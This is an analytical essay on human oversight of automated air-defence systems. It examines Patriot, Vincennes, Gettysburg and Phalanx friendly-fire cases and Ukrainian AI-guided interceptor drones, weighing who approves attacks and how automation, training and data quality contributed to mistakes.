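Inquiries into mistaken shootdowns provide the most detailed public evidence of how crews and automatic defences work together, because investigators can compare recorded data with what the crew remember. The best-documented accidents happened during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and a third aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, points out that Patriot had no role in defending against aircraft in that war. Its crews were there to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

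### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry.

Patriot's computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they allowed for the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

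The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had no picture of an aircraft, because Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The battery challenged the object and received no answer. According to the board, the crew then launched a missile in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. The lack of a reply seemed to confirm the symbol, but the computer had chosen that symbol partly because there was no reply, so the crew had little independent evidence.

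The aircraft's encrypted IFF (Mode 4) had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had checked it before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no problem. A procedure existed for flying home with broken IFF, but the Tornado's crew did not know they needed it. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted Mode 1 codes, but the battery had not loaded them.

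The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and they could not see the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without a network, not that the computer was firing by itself. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a better picture.

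The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. They may have counted from different moments, but the difference affects how much anyone could reasonably expect of the crew. With a minute, the crew could have waited for more data, and the board believed that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They could have done little more than read the symbol in ten seconds. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

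US Central Command's investigation blamed the aircraft's transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the battery, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it listed eight contributory factors, including Patriot's criteria, its rules of engagement and its crew training. Tighter criteria, unlike the repair of one transponder, could have protected any friendly jet that descended in the same way with the same fault.

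### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give people time to check again. According to Hawley, this precaution contributed to the next accident.

On 2 April electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant it as preparation, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to search for the missile and detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft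 carrier.

In this account, neither the crew nor the computer on the ground had selected White's aircraft. According to the published summary of the official investigation, reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had misidentified the jet itself as an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Tighter criteria might have saved White if the computer mislabelled his jet, but they might not have if the track was false, because the error would then have been in the radar data. Hawley's own 2007 paper also described a misclassified jet, and he gave the fuller version ten years later. His later account deserves weight because he led a human-factors study of the accidents, but the official summary does not settle which version is correct.

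The agreement of two batteries is weak confirmation, because radars of the same design with the same software are not independent sensors.

The most direct remedy would have been a separate command to fire, so that preparing a launcher could not start an engagement. Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. An army board thought that the officer had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand, but Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

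In the third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot attacked a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) identifies the fighter as an F-16 and reports that nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board adds that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Patriot launched nothing, so more human control over its launchers would not have prevented the attack. A shared picture of the positions of friendly batteries and aircraft would have been more useful, though the board cautions that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the three incidents.

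### Two wrong shots in eleven

During the 30 days of major combat, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board describes this as a ratio of 4,000 friendly objects to one enemy object. Hawley reports that US Patriot units made eleven engagements in all, so the two against friendly aircraft were 18 percent of the total.

The system's record looks much better when measured against sorties, with one mistaken shootdown per 20,500 flights. Both figures are correct. They differ so much because friendly flights far outnumbered real targets, just as ordinary vehicles far outnumber launchers on a busy road and can make most of a good detector's alerts false. To keep mistakes to 1 percent of engagements in the same traffic, Patriot could have wrongly attacked no more than about one sortie in 450,000. Even that understates the difficulty,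 because about 60 batteries could each observe the same flight. The board estimated that there were millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

With so many friendly flights, a missing IFF reply was also poor evidence of hostility. If transponders had failed on only 1 percent of sorties, about 410 friendly flights would have given no reply, compared with nine ballistic missiles. The board found that Mode 4 had in fact performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that no one had found the resolve to fix it. The board also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, which would reduce the number of friendly flights that a battery could mistake for an attack.

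Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested a simpler rule soon after the accidents. With the Iraqi air force grounded, he told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*), there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". The rule was sensible, but it would probably not have saved either aircraft, because limiting fire to one class of target does not protect an object that the machine wrongly puts in that class. The crews were already supposed to fire only at missiles, and both times the computer had reported a missile.

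Patriot crews also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The board counted eight successes and one probable success, while the army claimed nine out of nine. The missiles were fairly slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight, but their short range left crews little time to respond. Any remedy that slowed crews down would therefore have made such missiles harder to intercept.

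### Trained to trust the system

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's largely automatic operation suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley's research shows that adding a supervisor is not enough to prevent accidents.

Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could, and training did not cover the problem. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the army assigned less experienced crews to it and trained them less. Crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system "without question". An army board criticised the "rote drills" they practised and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to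 such a limited standard".

Crews had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. An army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) concluded that some of the skills needed to track all air traffic had deteriorated. Those skills might have led someone to ask why an anti-radiation missile would be flying along a route used by returning jets.

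The commander of the army's air-defence centre described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A supervisor who has had nothing to do for most of a shift must notice that an alert is different, work out what else is in the sky and decide whether the computer is wrong, possibly within seconds. Hawley argues that a system supervised by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He doubts that even good training can make people reliable at this task, because they must stay alert through long uneventful periods and understand the whole situation when something happens.

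Hawley had a personal stake in the explanation because he had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. However, the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions, and later tests support him. Hawley reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in 2006 trials of new Patriot software. The crews had completed their scheduled training but had not reached the required level of performance.

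The army added oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the computer's labels. It also tried out a coordination centre modelled on the combat information centres of Aegis ships, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage an engagement alone. A better-informed team can catch mistakes that a lone battery would miss, but only if its members can share what they know before the launcher fires.

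### When people misread the data

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had more time and better data than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the cruiser's crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the airliner had been climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian IFF code.

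One operator in the ship's control room, however, associated the aircraft with a military code, and others called out that it was descending towards the ship. The captain relied on these reports and gave permission to fire about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off. The investigators concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. Crew members expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly.

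People already controlled the decision to fire on Flight 655, so more human control would not have helped. A fixed rule against firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have spared the flight if the rule had used the ship's recorded data and not the labels that the crew had entered. A display that showed climb or descent prominently beside the aircraft's symbol might also have led the crew to correct their reports.

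In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, this time because of both faulty data and human error. Hours earlier, the carrier Harry S. Truman had launched a strike on the Houthis, who responded with drones and missiles. The returning jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the cruiser's team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the confusion partly to the cruiser's faulty IFF and to a data link with other ships and aircraft that had been unreliable for weeks. Because the cruiser's helicopter was landing, the crew had also reduced the radar's coverage until shortly before they fired. A radar plane overhead was having trouble too.

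People aboard Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the control room had just changed shifts and that the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. They could therefore attribute a missing friendly signal to the aircraft rather than to their own faulty equipment. A proper handover or a prominent on-screen warning could have alerted them to the fault before anyone fired.

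The captain decided to engage, and the ship launched two missiles in about a minute. The crew of one jet ejected before it was hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

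Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises too little joint training, sailors who did not challenge decisions forcefully enough, and poor cohesion in the strike group. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. These findings do not establish that the ship fired automatically.

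The IFF fault extended beyond Gettysburg. A navy officer told The War Zone that the problem was "across the board", and the navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. A software fault can endanger aircraft near every ship that uses the same version, whereas a tired captain endangers only those near one ship. Patriot's broad missile criteria may have posed the same kind of danger in 2003. Engineers can also correct shared software everywhere, if crews report the fault and somebody acts on the reports. On Gettysburg, information about the failures did not reach the people who needed it.

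### Phalanx and the recent friendly-fire cases

Phalanx has hit friendly ships while firing at other targets. In 1989, rounds fired at a falling drone killed an officer on USS Iwo Jima (see the previous section). In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar. A later Pentagon review found that the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, in its automatic target-acquisition mode, locked onto the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit Missouri, which was two or three miles away.

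In both accidents, the danger lay in where the gun's rounds would go after missing or passing through the target. The gun had not mistaken the ship for a missile, so better recognition of the ship would not have prevented either accident. Wider spacing between ships, or sectors in which the gun cannot fire, would address the danger more directly than asking an operator to approve a burst in two seconds.

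Recent friendly-fire cases so far add little evidence about automated air defence. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that people familiar with the loss of the three American F-15Es over Kuwait suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, which fits the Iranian pilots' account. *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (CBS News) reports a preliminary finding that an American F-16 went down near the strait on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The finding does not mention automation. The phrase does not imply that targeting software failed, because the Pentagon now intends to use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire", according to *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft* (Associated Press, 2026).

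| Case | What the machine indicated | Who or what fired | Change that might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The crew, in self-defence | Working IFF, tighter criteria or a delay |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile, probably a false track | Patriot, automatically, after an order meant as preparation | A separate command to fire |
| F-16 and Patriot radar, 2003 | Patriot mistakenly tracked the jet | The jet's pilot | A shared picture of friendly forces |
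| Flight 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | The crew, on the captain's decision | A clearer display of altitude changes |
| USS Missouri, 1991 | A target in the chaff cloud | Phalanx, automatically | A blocked sector of fire or wider spacing |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | "Unknown" aircraft, with faulty IFF | The crew, on the captain's decision | A warning that IFF was not working |

### Does a narrow defensive role make automation safe?

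Phalanx and similar defences have served for decades in dozens of countries, with few publicly known accidents. This record supports trusting machines with a narrow defensive task, but years in service are a poor measure of safety because they include time when the guns were on standby or there were no friendly aircraft nearby to fire on by mistake.

A more informative measure than years without an accident is the number of times a system in automatic mode has encountered something harmless that it might have attacked. If it has made no mistakes in *n* independent encounters, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate is roughly 3/*n*. A clean record over 3,000 encounters is compatible with an error rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, a system could attack 41 friendly flights in traffic like that over Iraq in 2003, when there were 41,000 sorties, even if each flight gave it only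 one opportunity. Armies do not publish the number of encounters, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly years without an accident indicate that a system is safe.

Patriot's history shows that years without a friendly-fire shootdown can be misleading. The army fielded the system in 1984, and its crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991 but no shootdowns. It later shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days. Hawley traces the crews' excessive trust partly to the system's celebrated performance in 1991, so the years without a shootdown may have made the accidents more likely.

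ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service, and that risks such as brittleness are design problems rather than operator problems. Patriot's broad missile criteria and all-or-nothing automatic mode fit that argument, but the army could have corrected the missing Mode 1 codes, the delayed radio equipment and the years of rote drills without redesigning the system. Certifying a weapon before purchase, as ARI proposes, could expose weak software, but it would not ensure that a battery sent to Kuwait had its radio equipment on arrival.

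A narrow role makes automation safer only if few harmless objects fit the target profile. Patriot's role, shooting at missiles, was narrow and legally simple. But the missiles were not easy to recognise, because Patriot's target profile overlapped with the flight paths of friendly jets, and thousands of those jets were in the air.

The accidents do not show that air defence would be safer without automation either. The Vincennes shootdown killed far more people than the Patriot accidents of 2003, and its decisive errors were human. Human approval is therefore not a safeguard by itself, although the death tolls cannot show whether crews or computers make fewer mistakes per engagement. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports a high degree of automation against a large ballistic missile attack, because operators who checked each shot could be overwhelmed. For such attacks he wants crews who have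 learned from experience when to trust the system and when to question it.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force insisted on approving every Patriot shot. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot crews to intercept, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened missile defence.

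## Terminal guidance and interceptor drones

The Patriot crews who shot down aircraft in 2003 saw them only as symbols on a screen. An interceptor drone carries a camera close to its target, so an operator can look at the object before destroying it. How much this helps depends on when the operator approves the attack and what the software does afterwards.

### Steering the last stretch

Terminal guidance is automatic steering onto a target in the last part of a weapon's flight. On a small attack drone, it starts when the pilot marks an object in the live video from the drone's camera. The software then tracks the object from frame to frame and steers towards it. This helps because the radio link often fails just before impact, when the drone is low, far from its operator and close to enemy jammers.

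A pilot who marks a truck has decided that it is a military objective, that the danger to people nearby is acceptable and that this drone should attack it. The software only has to keep tracking that truck, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the US directive.

Losing the link removes the pilot's chance to reconsider. If a bus stops beside the truck in the last ten seconds, a pilot with a working link can steer away, but the software continues the attack unless its designers programmed it to break off. Wood and colleagues call this use of autonomy a "fail-safe" because the mission can succeed despite jamming. They cite a "Last Mile module" that the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones offers for this purpose. In lift and railway signal design, the term has the opposite meaning, that a fault stops the machine. A drone designed that way would abort when it lost its link, which would be the safe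 response for the passengers on the bus.

If the truck disappears under trees, the software can aim for the place where the truck is predicted to come out, search for it again, or abandon the attack. Searching again is risky because, according to UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026), the software heads for whatever most closely matches an image in its memory. If that is a different truck, the drone has selected a target that no person approved, although its operator authorised it only to finish an attack.

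Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that this kind of guidance lets a drone recognise its target and make the final approach after a long loss of communication. She added that a human still has to be involved. Both statements can be true only if the human decides before the link fails or the link returns in time for a decision.

The software can also shift its aim while the link is working. The New York Times watched a test in which a pilot marked points near a moving minivan and the software adjusted the aim onto the vehicle (republished by Low, 2026, in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*). This adjustment is useful if the pilot's hand slipped, but it is a serious error if the pilot meant to hit a trench beside the road.

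### From radar cue to impact

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed attack drone, in effect a slow flying bomb. Russia launches hundreds of Shaheds and similar drones at Ukraine every day. The Ukrainian company SkyFall makes the P1-Sun, a small rocket-shaped drone that has four propellers and destroys them in the air. One version, the P1-Sun Long, has AI guidance.

Radar gives the crew the target's approximate position, altitude, speed and heading, and they send the interceptor to that area, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект допомагає знищувати "Шахеди"* (2026). Usually the pilot still has to find the Shahed by eye and close in on it. The P1-Sun Long's software takes over part of this work by locking onto targets up to 1 km away, depending on the camera, SkyFall told the defence news site Militarnyi in *P1-SUN Long* (2026).

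At a demonstration in a Ukrainian forest in June 2026, the software detected a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have, and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew the interceptor closer until the shape was clear on his screen. He ordered the software to follow the target and let go of the controls. Once the interceptor was close enough to strike, he pressed a button to start the final attack.

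The pilot therefore gave two orders, both after seeing the target. If the radar had sent him after a light aircraft, he could have noticed and turned back. The drone waited for his order to attack, so DroneXL (2026) goes too far in concluding that the P1-Sun turns the pilot into a supervisor.

The time available to check a target before impact depends on the direction of approach. The P1-Sun Long flies at about 310 km/h and an ordinary Shahed at about 185, so the interceptor closes the last kilometre in about 29 seconds from behind but only about seven from the front. The newsletter Tech Wars explains that a chase from behind can exhaust the battery, so good interceptions tend to come from an angle or head-on. These approaches leave less time to check the target. In a head-on approach at night, the pilot also has to hit a small, dark object at a closing speed near 500 km/h, which is the strongest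 argument for automating the final steering.

SkyFall trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions, together with simulations and a device that imitates the drone's heat signature. Combat footage shows a much wider range of weather and angles than the company could stage with replicas. But successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so the footage is less varied than the number of videos suggests. Similarly, Wood and colleagues calculate that the more than 800,000 frames used to train the algorithm of a South Korean anti-tank missile amount to less than ten hours of film.

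The content of the videos is a bigger concern than their number. Pilots record interceptions of objects they have already judged to be Russian drones. This footage is good for teaching software to find a Shahed but probably poor for teaching it to reject a light aircraft or a friendly drone. The size of the collection therefore indicates little about false positives. Dozens of companies train their software on the same videos, according to Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology hub, so interceptors from different makers may make the same mistakes.

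SkyFall can also update the software remotely, so when Russia alters the Shahed, crews can get a new model without sending their drones back to the factory. A faulty update would reach them just as quickly.

### What the 95 percent covers

On 8 June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that a company in the Brave1 programme had automated 95 percent of the interception process, "from drone launch to the destruction of the Shahed". Interfax-Ukraine reported his statement in *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region*. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Autonomous Technology to Hunt Down Shahed Drones* identifies the developer as MaXon Systems, a start-up founded in 2025, though some summaries mention the figure alongside SkyFall's drone.

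MaXon makes a fixed-wing interceptor. The company's chief executive, Oleksii Solntsev, described how it works in Forsal.pl's *Ukraińcy znaleźli sposób na roje Shahedów. Ta broń zmieni oblicze wojny*. The operator presses a button, and the drone takes off, climbs to a set height and waits. The operator then picks a target on a screen and starts the mission. Software flies the drone there, finds the Shahed, tracks it and brings the warhead within range. Many companies had already automated the last of these stages. A sergeant in a Ukrainian counter-drone platoon, cited in Dnes.bg's *Само 3500 долара*, considers it harder to get the interceptor into position.

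| Step | P1-Sun Long, June 2026 demonstration | MaXon interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Pilot | Operator presses a button |
| Choice of target | Pilot | Operator selects a track on a screen |
| Approach | Pilot flies | Software flies |
| Recognition | Software marks the object, pilot checks its shape | Software |
| Pursuit | Software, on the pilot's order | Software |
| Final attack | Pilot presses a button | Accounts differ |

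In his statement, Fedorov does not explain how the 95 percent figure was calculated. If it is a share of the work, the remaining 5 percent includes choosing what to destroy. MaXon interprets the figure differently, saying that the whole process ran automatically in 95 percent of cases and that operators corrected the route in some cases. These cases could be test flights, but they can't be confirmed kills, because the company had only several and a 95 percent share requires at least 20.

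On either reading, the figure excludes the work of the radar network that detects the Shahed. It also does not measure accuracy, since an interceptor could complete a flight automatically and still miss its target.

The two systems differ most in when the human decides. MaXon's operator orders the strike based on a moving symbol, before the interceptor's camera has seen anything, much as a Patriot crew does. Published accounts disagree about the operator's role after that. RazomUA's *One Click—and the Drone Flies Itself* reports that the operator can cancel the attack any time until impact. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża dron oparty na AI, który autonomicznie zestrzeliwuje rosyjskie Shahedy* (2026) reports that the operator takes over at the end and sets off the warhead. Both articles describe their version as keeping a human in the loop. But if the drone needs an order to detonate, a distracted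 operator will miss the interception, whereas if it attacks unless cancelled, a distracted operator may fail to stop it from destroying a friendly aircraft.

### Hit rates, totals and costs

OKDIARIO's *Ukraine's cheap interceptor drone, nicknamed 'the little bird,' is knocking Russian Shaheds* reports a claim by SkyFall, the manufacturer, that the P1-Sun is 80 to 100 percent effective, depending on the weather and the operator's experience. This 2026 figure doesn't separate interceptors with AI guidance from those without it. The company also reports dozens of AI-assisted hits between November 2025 and June 2026, among thousands of interceptions overall, but a hit rate can't be calculated without the number of misses. Experts interviewed by RBC-Ukraine said that automatic recognition reduces the possibility of error to zero, which no weapon achieves. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine a déjà testé au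 combat ses premiers drones* notes that no independent evaluation of MaXon's results has been published.

A fair comparison would take more data than these counts provide. If pilots hit 80 percent of the time and guided interceptors 90 percent, a trial would need roughly 200 launches of each kind to detect the difference reliably. It would also have to record jamming, which can change the result. If pilots hit 80 percent of targets when the link holds and none when it breaks, and jamming breaks it in half of all attacks, they hit 40 percent overall. Software that hits 80 percent with or without a link would double that rate, but a trial without jamming would show no difference.

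Official totals mostly combine all defences. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists fighter jets, helicopters, missiles, mobile gun teams, drone operators and electronic warfare as contributing to the total, but doesn't give a figure for each. The Insider reported in June that interceptor drones were shooting down as many as 45 percent of targets. The Public's *Ukraine is strengthening its air defences using AI and interceptor drones* gives an air force figure of more than 30,000 Russian drones destroyed by interceptors in March. Russia was launching a little over 200 Shahed-type drones a day at the time, or about 6,000 a month, so most of the 30,000 must have been smaller battlefield drones. SkyFall's own latest total for all P1-Sun versions, in Interfax-Ukraine's *Прикордонники перехопили реактивну "Герань-4"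 українським дроном P1-SUN* (November 2026), is more than 20,000 air targets.

Since the summer, Russia has increasingly used jet-powered Shaheds. They reach 500 km/h, faster than most interceptors, according to UNIAN's *Військові показали, як перехоплюють російський реактивний дрон "Герань-5" (відео)*.

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Ordinary ones stopped | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
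| September | 55% | More than 90% | President Zelensky |
| October | 66% | 89% | General Staff |
| 22–28 November | 77% | 91%, including decoys | General Staff |
| 6 December | At least 80% | 95–100%, depending on weather | Commander-in-chief Drapatyi |

The September rates come from UNN's *Zelenskyy stated that the interception rate of jet-powered "Shaheds" currently stands at* (2026) and the October rates from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down* gives the November figures. Although the interception rate for jet-powered drones rose, more of them got through in October than in September. About 1,200 got through in September. In October the ministry counted 2,688 interceptions, which at a rate of 66 percent implies some 4,000 launches and more than 1,300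 drones that got through.

F-16 fighters shoot down 40 percent of the jet-powered drones, Drapatyi said in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026), so the improvement is not necessarily due to interceptor drones, let alone to AI guidance. SkyFall's faster model for these targets, the JetKiller, now reaches 460 km/h.

Interceptor drones can be cheaper than the drones they destroy even when most of them miss. OKDIARIO, citing Reuters, puts the price of a P1-Sun at about $1,000, a Shahed at $50,000 to $100,000 and a Patriot PAC-3 missile at around $4 million. Destroying a Shahed with P1-Suns therefore costs an average of about $1,250 at an 80 percent hit rate and $5,000 at 20 percent. MaXon's drone costs about $3,500.

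SkyFall says it can make 50,000 interceptors a month, but its head of autonomy told the New York Times that training enough skilled pilots is the bigger challenge. The available pilots are on duty around the clock. Remote control helps share them between regions, because a pilot in Kyiv can fly an interceptor launched elsewhere. A National Guard crew used SkyFall's remote-control system to destroy a jet-powered Geran-5 in combat, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *SkyFall's P1-SUN JetKiller interceptor destroys Russian Geran-5 jet-powered drone*. Remote control adds an internet connection that can fail, which makes onboard guidance more valuable.

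### Launching on a radar alarm

None of the systems described so far launches automatically. MaXon's system could not do so in June 2026, though SkyFall said that month that it was testing an interceptor that would take off when radar detected an attack. A Brave1 representative told Kyodo News that Ukraine planned to expand fully autonomous navigation and terminal engagement by the end of the year, according to the aggregator Particle News. That plan does not necessarily include automatic launch, and public accounts up to early December do not show that any Ukrainian unit has fielded it. Russia has announced a coastal interceptor that uses a neural network in the final phase, but Defence Blog's *Russia develops new coastal drone interceptor* reports that an operator gives the launch command.

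Automatic launch would mainly help against jet-powered Shaheds. If a crew takes a minute to react, an ordinary Shahed flies 3 km in that time, while a jet-powered one flies more than 8 km, over a quarter of a typical interceptor's 30 km range.

The interceptor could take off by itself, fly towards the radar track and wait there for an operator's order to attack. A false alarm would then waste at most a cheap drone, provided that it could land or come down somewhere harmless. MaXon's interceptor, which can stay in the air for up to 70 minutes, suits this arrangement better than the P1-Sun Long, which can pursue a target for up to 17 minutes.

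A radar alarm could instead trigger the attack as well as the launch, unless the operator vetoed it. Whoever wrote the engagement criteria and switched the system on would then be the one approving the attack, as with a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Manufacturers could advertise both arrangements as "automatic launch", so readers can't tell from the term alone who approves the attack.

Both versions are vulnerable to decoys. In October the ministry counted 4,455 interceptions of ordinary Shaheds, lighter Gerbera drones and Parodiya decoys. The General Staff's figure for Shaheds alone suggests that about half of these were Gerberas and decoys. A launcher that responds to every alarm might run out of interceptors before the Shaheds arrive, though crews have the same problem if they can't tell the drones apart on radar.

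### Over a city and on the ground

A Shahed has nobody aboard and no civilian use, so recognising one correctly is nearly the whole legal judgement about the target. A strike on a vehicle or a person raises more questions. In SkyFall's forest tests, the company's software chased the replica and also locked onto an employee who was pretending to be a Russian soldier, then waited for the pilot to order a strike or stand down. Steering towards a person is much the same task as steering towards a drone, but an outline on a screen doesn't show whether the person is a civilian, or a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. Russia has reportedly already used a drone that picked its own ground target, at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July.

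When an interceptor hits the right target, the people most at risk are those underneath. UNN reported in late November that falling drone fragments in Kyiv had killed a woman and injured four other people. Terminal guidance makes a hit more likely but does not ensure that it happens over unpopulated ground. A pilot can wait for a safer place to strike if the target is still far from the city. To make the same decision, software would need a map of where it may attack and a rule for when waiting becomes more dangerous than the debris.

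Although interceptors are cheap, misidentifying a target can be serious. Losing a friendly drone is a nuisance, but Ukrainian fighters and helicopters also hunt Shaheds in the same airspace, and a 0.8 kg warhead could bring down a small aircraft. Radar alone may not distinguish a helicopter from a Shahed. Keeping the pilot's visual check before an attack is worthwhile because a pilot who sees the target's shape should catch that mistake.

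Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so a good safety record there would not show that an automatic interceptor is safe where airliners are flying. Ukraine has offered its interceptors, so far without AI, to Gulf states that used expensive missiles against Iranian Shaheds. An automatic mode that worked well over Kharkiv would need new tests, and probably narrower engagement criteria, before being used near Dubai.

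### One operator, many interceptors

A pilot who steers by hand can attack only one target at a time, but Russia sends Shaheds in clusters from several directions. If a piloted interception takes ten minutes, a crew can manage six an hour, so 60 Shaheds in an hour require ten crews. DroneXL (2026) reports that MaXon automated the whole flight because of this problem and because piloted interceptors performed poorly in bad weather. MaXon says one crew can run several of its interceptors and divide the targets among them. It eventually wants one command centre to control launchers hundreds of kilometres away.

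Automation may also improve the human decision. A pilot chasing a dark object at 300 km/h has little attention left to identify it. In the forest test, the pilot had let go of the controls before the final order, so he was free to look at the target.

That advantage disappears when several interceptors arrive together. Suppose one operator oversees 12 interceptions in ten minutes, and each needs seven seconds of attention just before impact. This adds up to only 84 of the 600 seconds, but if the impacts are randomly timed, each interception has about a 23 percent chance of overlapping with another. With 24 interceptions, the chance is 42 percent. Overlaps would be more common if the attacks were clustered. An operator with a light average workload can therefore be unable to check many targets properly.

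Designers can have the operator approve the attack earlier, on the map, when there is more time but no picture of the target. They can have the software space out the interceptors' arrivals. Or they can make each interceptor break off unless the operator confirms, then try again or take another target. Solntsev says MaXon's drone has enough energy to abandon one chase and begin a second, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit*. Breaking off by default protects friendly aircraft but lets some Shaheds through. Over a city, where a Shahed that gets through may kill people in their homes, commanders will be tempted to reverse the default, so that interceptors attack unless the operator stops them.

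Automation can also erode operators' skills over time. MaXon's operators still corrected the route in some trials. They could do this because they knew how an interception should look. Operators who have only ever selected symbols may not know this, and Patriot's crews lost some of their air-tracking skills in a similar way. Solntsev compares his planned command centre to Patriot, which has one control post and many launchers. Under that arrangement, one misunderstood order led to the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003.

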